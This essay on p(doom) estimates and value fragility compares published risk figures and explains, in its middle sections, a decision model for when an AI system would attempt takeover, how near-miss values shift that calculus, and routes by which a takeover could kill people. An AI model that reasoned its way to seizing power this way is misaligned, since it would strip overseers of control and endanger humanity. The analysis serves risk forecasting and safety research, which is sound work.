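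Trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Even if few people have the right values, fragile value needn't mean a large loss if those people can make deals like this.

Values that almost match ours could make such deals harder. In one of the essay's examples, two people who worship different gods want the same things for incompatible purposes, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, an AI system that wants to fill the galaxies with almost the right kind of mind may be a worse trading partner for us than one whose values are less like ours.

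Some groups might also make threats instead of offers, for instance to create suffering unless others hand over resources. If such threats can be prevented, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could produce a future worth more than 0.5 on most of the views they consider, though probably not on views where value is proportional to resources. If even a few threats are carried out, the future is much worse on most views.

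### When a yes-or-no estimate is enough

The probability of catastrophe is a good substitute for the expected fraction of value lost if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. With a 20 per cent chance of a worthless future, the expected loss is 24 per cent if the other futures average 95 per cent of the best possible value, but 60 per cent if they average only 50 per cent. In the second case, quoting only the 20 per cent would be badly misleading.

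In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the assumption of two clusters Dichotomy. They define it as the view that futures cluster near zero and around some high value, with very few in between, and that no action can move a future outside these clusters. They discuss it because it would support Bostrom's maxipok rule, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. They reject all three arguments they consider for Dichotomy.

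Bostrom suggested that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. A society that could achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could hold power forever and never care about what is good. Even people too rich to have any selfish use for the rest of their money might spend it on a mistaken idea of what is good, such as building endless temples to the wrong god.

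Another argument is that value has a low upper limit, so almost any surviving civilisation gets close to it. This works only if the limit is low enough for most futures to approach but high enough that we haven't already reached it. MacAskill and Assadi also think that value has no lower limit. If so, some futures could be anywhere from neutral to extremely bad, rather than clustered near zero.

The last argument is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the others. If typical good uses produce less than a thousandth as much value, a civilisation that misses the best use achieves almost nothing by comparison. Forethought warns against supporting this argument with the fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most possible arrangements aren't cars either, but General Motors still makes cars, so the argument has to be judged by how good the likely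 uses are.

The evidence on this is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure works the same way.

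The second and third arguments start from opposite beliefs about fragility. If value is very robust, nearly every surviving future is close to the best, and the only catastrophes are extinction and perhaps a few alien futures. If value is extremely fragile, nearly every future without exactly the right values is close to worthless. A yes-or-no estimate can work well in either case, but it works badly if slightly wrong values produce a future worth 0.3 or 0.6 of the best one.

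### If different groups share the universe

Even extreme fragility produces two clusters only if a single set of values controls everything. MacAskill and Assadi's main reply to all three arguments is that different groups may divide the universe. Star systems could be much easier to defend than to attack, and then the first division might last indefinitely.

Suppose value is proportional to resources. People or AI systems with the right values control a share s, and the rest belongs to groups whose near-miss values make each unit of resources worth f. The future is then worth

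s + (1 − s) × f.

| Share controlled by the right values | Extreme fragility (f = 0.01) | Partial fragility (f = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

If value is extremely fragile, the future's value is roughly the share that agents with the right values control, which could be anywhere from none to all. If value is only partially fragile, a future in which they control nothing is still worth 0.3 of the maximum. In that case, a 30 per cent share would put the future's value almost exactly at a halfway threshold, where a yes-or-no figure is least informative.

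Some critics think a division of resources could support two clusters of outcomes. If there were thousands of independent groups, good and bad choices would average out, and every surviving future would be worth about the same. For example, if each of 1,000 equal groups had a 30 per cent chance of having the right values, the groups that had them would nearly always hold between 26 and 34 per cent of resources. With extreme fragility, almost all surviving futures would be worth about 0.3.

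That would be a cluster, but a yes-or-no estimate wouldn't show that survivors lose 70 per cent of the best feasible value. Anything that raised each group's chance to 40 per cent would also move the whole cluster, which Dichotomy rules out.

Other critics say that MacAskill and Assadi chose too strong a version of Bostrom's position. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by whether it usually leads to better decisions than other simple rules. It might do so even if Dichotomy is only roughly true, for instance if most permanent mistakes leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been. Forethought describes maxipok as a rule of thumb but argues against the more precise principle that, in the most important decisions, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Finding exceptions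 refutes that principle but doesn't show how often the rule of thumb fails.

Another defence of yes-or-no estimates, which doesn't need two clusters, is that perhaps only extinction has permanent effects, while dictatorships and bad values eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi think this is unlikely, because advanced AI could copy itself exactly and enforce the same constitution indefinitely. They add that the defence would justify counting only the end of the civilisation that humans started. An AI takeover that killed everyone wouldn't count if the AI systems carried on, because that civilisation would continue.

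### How a yes-or-no figure can mislead a decision

Forethought also gives a formula for separating the two ways an action can change the value of the future. Let P_x be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if you take action x, and K_x the expected value of the future if you do avoid one. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline in which you do nothing useful. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

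(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the effect of changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second is the effect of making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. A yes-or-no estimate measures only the first.

MacAskill and Assadi apply this to an imagined world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. So P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95 × K_b, and the change is

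(1 − 0.99) × K_b + 1 × (0.95 × K_b − K_b) = 0.01 × K_b − 0.05 × K_b = −0.04 × K_b.

The government removes the whole risk of extinction but does five times as much harm as good. The probability of catastrophe falls from 1 per cent to 0, while the expected fraction of value lost, if K_b is 0.5, rises from 50.5 to 52.5 per cent. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

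Suppose instead that value is so fragile that the same loss of diversity would destroy 95 per cent of the future's value. Forming the government would then be an existential catastrophe, and a drastic-loss estimate would count it. The estimate goes wrong in the original case because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as drastic but much larger than the risk the government removes.

### Futures worse than extinction

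Futures worse than extinction score below 0, so someone who only uses scores between 0 and 1 will underestimate the loss.

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. One person is certain that the future will be worth 0.6, while another gives an 80 per cent chance to the best feasible future and a 20 per cent chance to one worth −1. Both expect to lose 40 per cent of the value, although only the second fears something worse than extinction. If the second person counted the bad future as 0, their expected loss would fall to 20 per cent, and they would seem more optimistic than the first.

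Terrible futures could dominate the estimate. Forethought argues that a hell with ten times as many victims would be about ten times as bad, however bad it was to begin with. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the worst feasible future scores −10,000 on one view, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would cancel a near-certainty of the best future.

Critics disagree about how likely such futures are. One argues that beings with terrible lives would end them if they could, so suffering on a huge scale is unlikely unless someone creates it deliberately as a threat. But whoever designed or owned these beings might prevent them from ending their lives. Others have complained that Forethought's *Better Futures* essays say too little about negative futures. The series concentrates on making good futures better, but MacAskill writes there that the risk of enormous suffering deserves to be taken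 seriously. His draft estimate is that suffering should get around four to ten times as much weight as happiness.

An AI system with almost the right values may be more dangerous here than one with alien values. If its goal is a world full of minds but it is slightly wrong about how to treat them, it could create suffering on an enormous scale, whereas a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create anything that can suffer.

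In the five-outcome example, survival under near-miss AI rule had a value of 0.01 in the fragile case. If its value were −1 instead, the expected fraction lost would rise from about 53 to more than 63 per cent. The estimates for extinction, loss of control and drastic loss would stay the same, because each either counts this outcome in full or doesn't count it. Anyone who thinks futures this bad are a real possibility should report their probability separately.

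## How fragility can change a death-toll estimate through what AI systems do

A death-toll estimate doesn't depend on what a surviving world would be worth. Value fragility could still change it indirectly, by giving AI systems a stronger reason to seize power, since their attempts to do so may kill people.

Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* considers three ways fragility could matter. First, it could affect what the future is worth after an AI system has taken over, which was Yudkowsky's original concern. Second, it could affect whether a system tries to take over when doing so would be very easy. Third, it could affect whether a system tries when takeover would be difficult. Only the second and third could change how many takeovers happen.

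### What the AI system has to weigh

Carlsmith describes an AI system's incentives using five factors:

- Non-takeover satisfaction (H): how much it values the best outcome it could get without seizing power.
- Ambition (A): how much it values the world it expects after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition (I): how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Success probability (p): how likely it thinks its best plan is to work.
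- Failed-takeover aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing. Let F be the value it puts on a failed attempt, which is lower the more averse it is.

We can combine these in a simple formula. An attempt has an expected value of p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F, and the system prefers it to the peaceful alternative if that is more than H. As long as success is worth more to it than failure, this means

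p > (H − F) / (A − I − F).

Suppose success is worth 1 to the system and failure is worth 0, unless it especially fears failing. The table shows how likely success must be before it tries:

| Value of human rule to the AI system | No special aversion | Dislikes the means (I = 0.1) | Fears failure (F = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 99% | Never tries | 99.5% |

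### When taking over is very easy

In the classic argument for AI takeover, a superintelligence has so many ways to seize power that it is almost certain to succeed, and it can probably find one it doesn't object to. It will therefore try if it prefers ruling to the alternative even slightly. Even a system that would get 99 per cent of what it wants under human rule might seize power to get the last 1 per cent.

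This argument doesn't depend on value fragility. Carlsmith points out that it could apply even to a very virtuous superintelligence, which might take control by legal and ethical means because it could do more good that way. It would hold back only if it objected to ruling as such, for example because it cared about fairness and pluralism. Yudkowsky has described several approaches to alignment, including one he considers too difficult, which is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection. That system would run the future without letting anyone stop it, so people would lose control even though they had avoided the problem of fragile value.

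If you expect takeover to be this easy, coming to believe in fragility gives you little reason to think takeover is more likely. It might give you reason to expect a more violent takeover, since a system with exactly the right values would presumably avoid killing people.

### When taking over is hard

How bad the alternative is matters much more if the system might well fail. Suppose that people, if they stay in power, will eventually use advanced technology to optimise the future intensely for human values. An AI system with near-miss values may then expect a future that is almost worthless to it. Fragility could lower H in the table from 0.6 to 0.05, and the system would then accept a 5 per cent chance of success instead of requiring 60 per cent.

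This makes a difference only if the AI system's chance of success is between 5 and 60 per cent. Above that range it would try anyway, and below it the system wouldn't try in either case. To raise a death-toll estimate because of fragility, a forecaster therefore has to expect AI systems to spend some time in this range.

The indirect effect depends on how fragile the AI system's values are, which is a separate question from how fragile human value is. Someone might think that a comfortable world with a few flaws is nearly as good as the best possible one, but have no reason to expect an AI system to be so easily satisfied. People with different ethical views can therefore agree on the size of the effect, because it depends on a prediction about what AI systems will want and do.

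### From more attempts to more deaths

More attempts don't lead to a proportional increase in deaths, because some of them fail and some takeovers kill few people. Suppose a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Let half of successful takeovers and a fifth of failed ones kill that many. These probabilities are invented:

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Chance of catastrophe |
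|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems fairly content with human rule | 10% | 90% | 4.7% |
| AI systems that find human rule worthless | 20% | 60% | 7.6% |

The number of attempts doubles, but the estimate rises by only about 60 per cent, because discontented systems are willing to try with a lower chance of success.

However, the extra attempts could be deadlier than the example assumes. According to Redwood Research's notes, weaker AI systems would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure power without killing. Failed attempts could also kill many people. If fragility mainly leads systems to act before they are overwhelmingly powerful, it adds takeovers in which mass killing is most useful to them.

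### What could break the chain

An AI system's values might be easy to satisfy. If it could get nearly everything it wanted from one galaxy, people could give it that galaxy and keep the rest, so fragility would hardly matter. People might also care enough about AI systems to leave them something without being asked, or might never optimise the future very hard.

A short time horizon has a similar effect. A system that cares about finishing its present task, following instructions or receiving its next reward has little reason to object to what people might build in a million years, so it is less likely to take over. But Redwood Research points out that an impatient system that did take over would be more likely to kill people, since it wouldn't want to slow down to keep them alive.

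Some systems might be unwilling to deceive or kill, whatever the results. Fragility is mainly a claim about values that rank whole futures, so it is harder to apply to a rule against certain actions. As the table shows, a moderate dislike of deceiving or killing is enough to stop a system that is satisfied with human rule, but barely affects one that finds human rule worthless. The dislike would have to be very strong to stop the systems that fragility makes dangerous.

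Carlsmith emphasises sharing power because people can choose to do it. Suppose people offer a system 10 per cent of all resources, and it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will keep their word. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer raises the value it places on human rule from 0.05 to only about 0.1. If that share would give it 99 per cent of what it wants, the value rises to about 0.52. People could increase the effect in both cases by making the promise more credible.

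An AI system can have less to gain from a takeover if it must share power with systems that have different values. If ten systems had to take over together and split the proceeds equally, each might expect only a tenth of what it would get by ruling alone. If ruling alone is worth 1 to each system and human rule is worth 0.05, they would need a 50 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, instead of 5 per cent.

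It's less clear that dividing a human future among many different groups would make it better by an AI system's values. Carlsmith imagines each group filling its part of the universe with a different office supply. Someone who values none of those supplies gains nothing from the variety. He knows of no strong argument that dividing power solves the problem for those whose exact values nobody shares, though he thinks interaction between the groups might produce something better than separate, intensely optimised territories.

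### AI systems that care a little

Near-miss values could also reduce the number of deaths. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that whether people survive a takeover depends mainly on whether AI systems care about them even slightly, because sparing them would take so few resources. In the discussion of Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

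Christiano compared this with how people spend money. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on respecting gods they don't believe in. He argued that AI systems' preferences would probably be messy too, and that there are many ways a system might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

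A system with near-miss values seems more likely to care in this way than one with alien values. If so, training that gets AI values almost right could save billions of lives, but the future could still lose most of its potential value if value is fragile. In the fragile case of the five-outcome example, suppose the 5 per cent chance that everyone dies is replaced by an additional 5 per cent chance that people survive under the rule of an AI with near-miss values. The estimated chance of extinction falls from 5 per cent to zero, but the chance of losing more than half of the future's value stays at 50 per cent.

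Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring is itself fragile. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online material for their book, they accept that AI systems might end up with some humanlike preferences, but doubt that these would give anyone a good life. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat other animals alive. Similarly, an AI system that wanted to preserve people might first edit them to suit its other preferences.

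Yudkowsky and Soares also suppose that a system spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these examples to illustrate how many ways a system could care slightly wrongly, not as predictions.

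Only some of these futures involve mass death. If humanity were stuck forever with today's morals, it would lose a great deal, but everyone would still be alive. Fragility in the usual sense is enough to make such a world disappointing. It raises a death-toll estimate only if most slightly wrong ways of caring about people would kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems' values to be further from ours than in the usual thought experiment, where a system lacks only a taste for novelty. They think engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost certainly stop that system before it acted on the mistake. They see most of the danger in systems with values much further from ours, which would be dangerous even if value were fairly robust.

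### Whether slight caring would be enough

In the discussion of Redwood Research's notes, one reader objected that a system that cares slightly about people might still devote no resources to them. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the universe is an enormous amount of matter, so a system might likewise prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer one more galaxy of whatever it likes best.

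Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices for people, which is more than a slight preference. He thought many humans care this way. Even fairly utilitarian people, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, because they care about beings who already exist and don't just compare possible arrangements of matter.

This disagreement matters for fragility because the same assumption about what AI systems value affects both whether they try to take over and whether people survive if they succeed. If AI systems care only about the final arrangement of matter, and twice the resources are always twice as good for them, they will place little value on a future under human rule, and any slight concern they have for people will probably be outweighed by other uses for the resources people need. If they have limited ambitions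 and some respect for those already here, they have less reason to take over and more reason to spare people if they do.

Another possible reason for survival is trade. An AI system might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would trade for them. It might also take part in acausal trade, a bargain in which parties who can't communicate each act on predictions of what the other would do. Greenblatt estimated that trade accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the plausibility of slight concern for people, and that the possibility of AI systems caring for their own reasons accounts for the other 40 per cent. Trade doesn't require near-miss values, because a system with goals completely unlike ours could also gain from it.

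### How many people a takeover would kill

*But why would the AI kill us?* explains why an AI system that is completely indifferent to people could kill them. It could use the energy in living things, or enclose the sun to collect its power, which would make people freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, so the system would be safer if it got rid of them. Soares thinks that making a system care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely, and cites the fragility of value as part of the reason.

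This, together with the book's view that an AI system would almost certainly kill everyone, is the case for expecting nearly all takeovers to end in extinction. But Soares told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against people getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about which of these outcomes was most likely because he cared much more about losing the rest of the universe.

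Christiano thought there was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A delay of a few days would barely matter to AI systems as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war. Weaker systems might also kill people to win a conflict with humanity, and some systems might want to turn Earth into a data centre or might dislike people. He thought complete indifference was a possible cause, but less likely than any of these.

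Redwood Research's notes put numbers on three routes to death, assuming that misaligned AI systems have taken over:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including extinction |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
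| The takeover itself, if growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |

These add up to the notes' overall extinction estimate of about 25 per cent. Greenblatt guessed that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive in 85 per cent of takeovers, and that this motive would fail about a fifth of the time because of impatience, competition or error. He counted extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, so a forecast that stops at 2100 should use a lower figure.

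Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. If the second figure also covers only industrial growth, adding the other causes brings the chance of extinction to about a third.

Some other guesses are lower and some are higher. A reader of the notes gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AI systems would have any reason to care even a little, and about a 1 per cent chance that they would get such a preference from training. More optimistic people have guessed that, if humanity lost power, it would have perhaps an 80 per cent chance of surviving until at least 2100.

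Some people expect an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, with little chance of anything in between. People would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, so an AI system would either lose or have a reason to kill them all. Similarly, few plane crashes kill about half of the passengers. One estimate based on this reasoning is that a takeover would kill 89 per cent of people on average.

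Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares didn't count an AI system replacing people with an improved imitation of humanity as survival. People discussing Greenblatt's notes also disagreed about whether scanning somebody's brain without consent and running the copy on a computer counts as death. Greenblatt was inclined not to call this death if the person would be fine with it on reflection, though he said the choice made little difference to his numbers.

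The notes' original figures imply a 5 per cent probability of extinction. With a 20 per cent chance of takeover, that probability rises to about 6.5 per cent if a third of takeovers end in extinction, and to nearly 20 per cent if almost all do. None of these estimates comes from an experiment or a record of past takeovers.

The claim that fragility matters only to estimates that count value is therefore slightly too strong. Under a death-toll definition, fragility has no direct effect on the estimate. Anyone who raises an extinction estimate because of its indirect effect needs reasons to think that AI systems would judge human rule to be poor, that this would lead some of them to try to take over, and that the extra attempts would kill more people than the systems' close but imperfect concern for people would save.

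## Comparing published estimates and stating one's own

The same person can give very different probabilities for different events, though most lists of p(doom) quote only one number per person. In 2023 Christiano answered several versions of the question at once, so readers can see how his estimates relate to each other.

### Christiano's three answers

Christiano gave a 22 per cent probability to an AI takeover. He gave 20 per cent to most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and 46 per cent to humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future in that period.

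These events overlap. The 22 per cent for takeover consists of 15 per cent for takeover by AI systems that people build and 7 per cent for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. The 20 per cent for most people dying consists of 11 per cent for deaths in a takeover, which is half of the takeover estimate, and 9 per cent for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war.

The 46 per cent is the sum of 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for other mass deaths, and 15 per cent for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy". We can divide these estimates into five parts that don't overlap, and ask how changing our minds about value would affect each. The table assumes that a world without people is worth nothing.

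| Part | Probability | Direct effect on the 46 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, most people die | 11% | None |
| AI takeover, most people survive | 11% | Some could stop counting if value is robust |
| Most people die for other reasons | 9% | None |
| Humanity messes up its future in another way | 15% | Some could stop counting if value is robust |
| None of these | 54% | Some could start counting if value is fragile |

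Christiano counts every takeover in full, although he says that a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future. Someone who accepts his probabilities and then becomes convinced that value is fragile would therefore add nothing for takeovers. They could still add some of the remaining 54 per cent if they think people would often stay in charge and pursue slightly wrong values. Adding a third of it would raise the estimate from 46 to 64 per cent. Someone who thought every future in which people survive was good enough would report only 20 per cent. The estimate for deaths would be 20 per cent in either case.

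The 54 per cent isn't quite the probability of a good future, because a future can be neither good nor irreversible. One reader gave the example of an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years and then loses power.

Christiano's 22 per cent also depends on the AI systems' values, not only on whether humans lose control. He defines takeover as AI systems governing the world when we have failed to build systems that share our values or care a lot about helping us. This excludes benevolent AI rule, so an estimate that covered every permanent loss of control could be higher. It's unclear whether AI systems whose values are close to ours, but not the same, "share our values". If the phrase only requires similar values, fragility doesn't change the estimate. If it requires values that would produce a good world, someone who believes value is fragile will think fewer systems qualify and might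 raise the 22 per cent.

AI Impacts' respondents estimated the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and none of Christiano's three headline figures measures quite the same risk. The closest match starts with takeover plus other mass deaths, which is 31 per cent if we treat those deaths as extinction, as he implicitly did. Some of the other 15 percentage points might also count, since most people would have no power under a permanent dictatorship. His answer to AI Impacts' question would therefore probably be between 31 and 46 per cent.

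Christiano gave a lower figure in an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. Discussing what fraction of our expected future we lose by getting alignment wrong, he said alignment alone was "like 10% doominess". His 2023 figure of 46 per cent also covers wars and human mistakes, and it counts each bad future in full, so the difference doesn't show that his worry had more than quadrupled. The 10 and 22 per cent figures could be consistent if he thought an average takeover would lose a little under half of the future's expected value, but he didn't say whether he thought that.

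### MacAskill's low risk and large loss

MacAskill combines a fairly low probability of AI takeover with a very large expected loss of value. In an endnote to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent. More recently, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gave a range of 1 to 10 per cent for existential risk from AI, but added that it "depends on what exactly you mean by that". He also mentioned 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a risk that is high but not extremely high, a range meant to include people more worried than he is.

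In the same comment, MacAskill said he expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes fine. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future's value. Guaranteeing survival would raise it by 2 points, to 10 per cent. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

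The two gains add up to 74 points, but the whole loss is 92. Gaining the other 18 points requires both improvements together. The 2 per cent is the value gained by guaranteeing survival, not the risk of failing to survive, which is 20 per cent in this illustration. The gain is small because the future wasn't expected to be worth much even if civilisation survived.

MacAskill also worries about small groups of people seizing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he called this risk about as important as misaligned AI takeover. Importance depends on the stakes as well as the probability, so we can't infer from that remark how likely he thinks a human takeover is.

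The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds similar views. His numbers are easy to confuse with MacAskill's because he quotes MacAskill just before giving them. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent, and the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8 per cent. He said most of the lost value will probably be due to suboptimal futures instead.

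Bentham's Bulldog got the 2.6 per cent by multiplying five probabilities:

- 90 per cent that people build superintelligent agents
- 30 per cent that these don't turn out aligned by default
- 30 per cent that better alignment methods also fail
- 40 per cent that no near miss persuades people to shut the systems down
- 80 per cent that the AI systems are able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone.

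The last step includes disempowerment, but elsewhere in the review he calls the result his credence in extinction. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the extinction description in his reply. Someone who read only that quotation would think the number excluded worlds with survivors. Neither figure depends directly on fragility, and the review doesn't estimate the loss from suboptimal futures, where fragility would matter most.

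### How to match two estimates

Before comparing two estimates, check five things:

1. The event. Include any threshold for deaths or lost value.
2. The cause. Check whether misuse by people counts.
3. The date. "By 2100", "within ten years of powerful AI" and "ever" are different periods.
4. The conditions. An estimate may assume rapid progress, or that nobody tries to prevent the catastrophe.
5. The people. Find out who answered and how the organisers chose them.

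The conditions attached to an estimate are easy to miss because the number looks the same without them. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that people build at 15 per cent, but said it would be about 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to avoid it. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80 to 90 per cent likely. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies have their own reasons to make products that do what customers want.

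Another reader thought disaster was at least 95 per cent likely if society's response proved inadequate. That is compatible with a low overall estimate. If someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a response that removes the risk, and a 95 per cent chance of disaster otherwise, their overall estimate is 19 per cent.

The physicist Michael Nielsen objects to the idea of a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, says he often heard people at AI companies use the phrase as if their own choices made no difference. An overall estimate includes a forecast of people's choices but doesn't show it separately. Giving one probability for a strong response to the risk and another for a weak response would largely answer Nielsen's objection.

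### Which bounds remain

If every outcome that counts under one estimate also counts under another, the first probability can't be higher than the second. The probability of extinction is therefore at most the probability of extinction or disempowerment, if the cause, date and conditions are the same. This may not hold if the dates differ. For example, extinction by 2100 could be more likely than extinction or disempowerment by 2050, because each includes outcomes the other leaves out.

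These bounds apply to one person with consistent beliefs, and to the medians and means of a group whose members each answer both questions consistently. They don't apply to two different groups, and even random samples from one group can break them. AI Impacts' respondents, for example, gave the narrower question about control a higher mean than the broader one.

It's tempting to add that disempowerment is at most as likely as drastic loss. That is true only if every disempowerment is a drastic loss, so a single possible case of benevolent AI rule is enough to break the rule. To get from one to the other you need to know how likely a drastic loss is with disempowerment and without it. Writing D for extinction or disempowerment and L for drastic loss,

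P(L) = P(D) × P(L given D) + [1 − P(D)] × P(L given not D).

Suppose two people both put D at 10 per cent. One thinks value is fragile and expects a drastic loss in 80 per cent of cases with disempowerment and 30 per cent of cases without it, which gives a 35 per cent probability of drastic loss. The other thinks value is fairly robust and expects a drastic loss in 50 and 5 per cent of those cases, which gives 9.5 per cent. A reader who knew only their estimates of D could not work out either result. If extinction always counts as a drastic loss, a person's extinction estimate gives a minimum for their probability of drastic loss, but nothing gives a maximum.

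People sometimes reconcile two surveys by guessing the missing number. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports Bensinger's 2021 survey, compared it with an older poll of attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The attendees had estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. The commenter suggested that they might have thought this was less than a quarter of the total existential risk from AI. That may be right, but the poll can't confirm it because the attendees didn't estimate the total.

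Another approach is to divide one published estimate by another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12 per cent and at least a 9 per cent chance of extinction by 2050. If all of those extinctions count as doom, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). A commenter called this overconfident and noted that Christiano's 20 per cent estimate for most people dying is only 43 per cent of his 46 per cent estimate.

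Christiano's 46 per cent includes human mistakes that Buterin may not have had in mind. If Buterin meant only AI takeover, the better comparison is with Christiano's 22 per cent for takeover, which includes 11 per cent for takeover in which most people die. Changing this one definition raises the share of Christiano's bad outcomes in which most people die from 43 to 50 per cent. Some difference from Buterin's estimate remains, and it may be larger than it looks, since most people dying is less extreme than extinction.

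There are also bounds between a yes-or-no estimate and the expected fraction of value lost, if no future is worse than extinction. Let P be the probability of losing more than a fraction t of the best feasible value. Then

t × P ≤ expected fraction lost ≤ P + t × (1 − P).

A 20 per cent chance of losing more than half of the future's value implies an expected loss of between 10 and 60 per cent. The loss is near 10 per cent if catastrophes only just cross the threshold and every other future is perfect, and near 60 per cent if catastrophes leave nothing of value and every other future loses just under half. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the same probability implies a loss of between 18 and 92 per cent. The upper bounds no longer hold if some futures are worse than extinction.

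### The researchers' 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that doom is nearly certain, partly because AI experts have a median p(doom) of about 5 per cent and superforecasters are usually below 1 per cent. The expert figure matches AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the superforecaster figure matches the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, about a thirteenth of the experts' 5 per cent.

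The estimates cover different events, since AI Impacts included severe disempowerment and the tournament didn't. The deadlines and survey years also differ, but that probably explains little of the gap, because AI Impacts got much the same answers with a 100-year limit as without one, and the same median in 2022 as in 2023.

We can use the tournament to see how much the choice of respondents matters. Its AI experts answered the same question as the superforecasters at the same time, and their median was 3 per cent, about 8 times as high. The remaining gap, between the tournament experts' 3 per cent and the 5 per cent from AI Impacts' researchers, is a factor of about 1.7.

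We can't attribute this whole factor to adding disempowerment to the question, because the two projects also recruited different kinds of experts. If AI Impacts' researchers would have given extinction alone 1 per cent, the definition would account for a factor of 5, and the difference between them and the superforecasters for a factor of 2.6. If they would have given 4 per cent, the factors would be about 1.25 and 10.5. Nobody asked them about extinction alone, so we can't separate the two effects.

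Value fragility could explain only part of whatever share is due to the definition, because it would affect only respondents who took "similarly severe" to mean about as bad as extinction.

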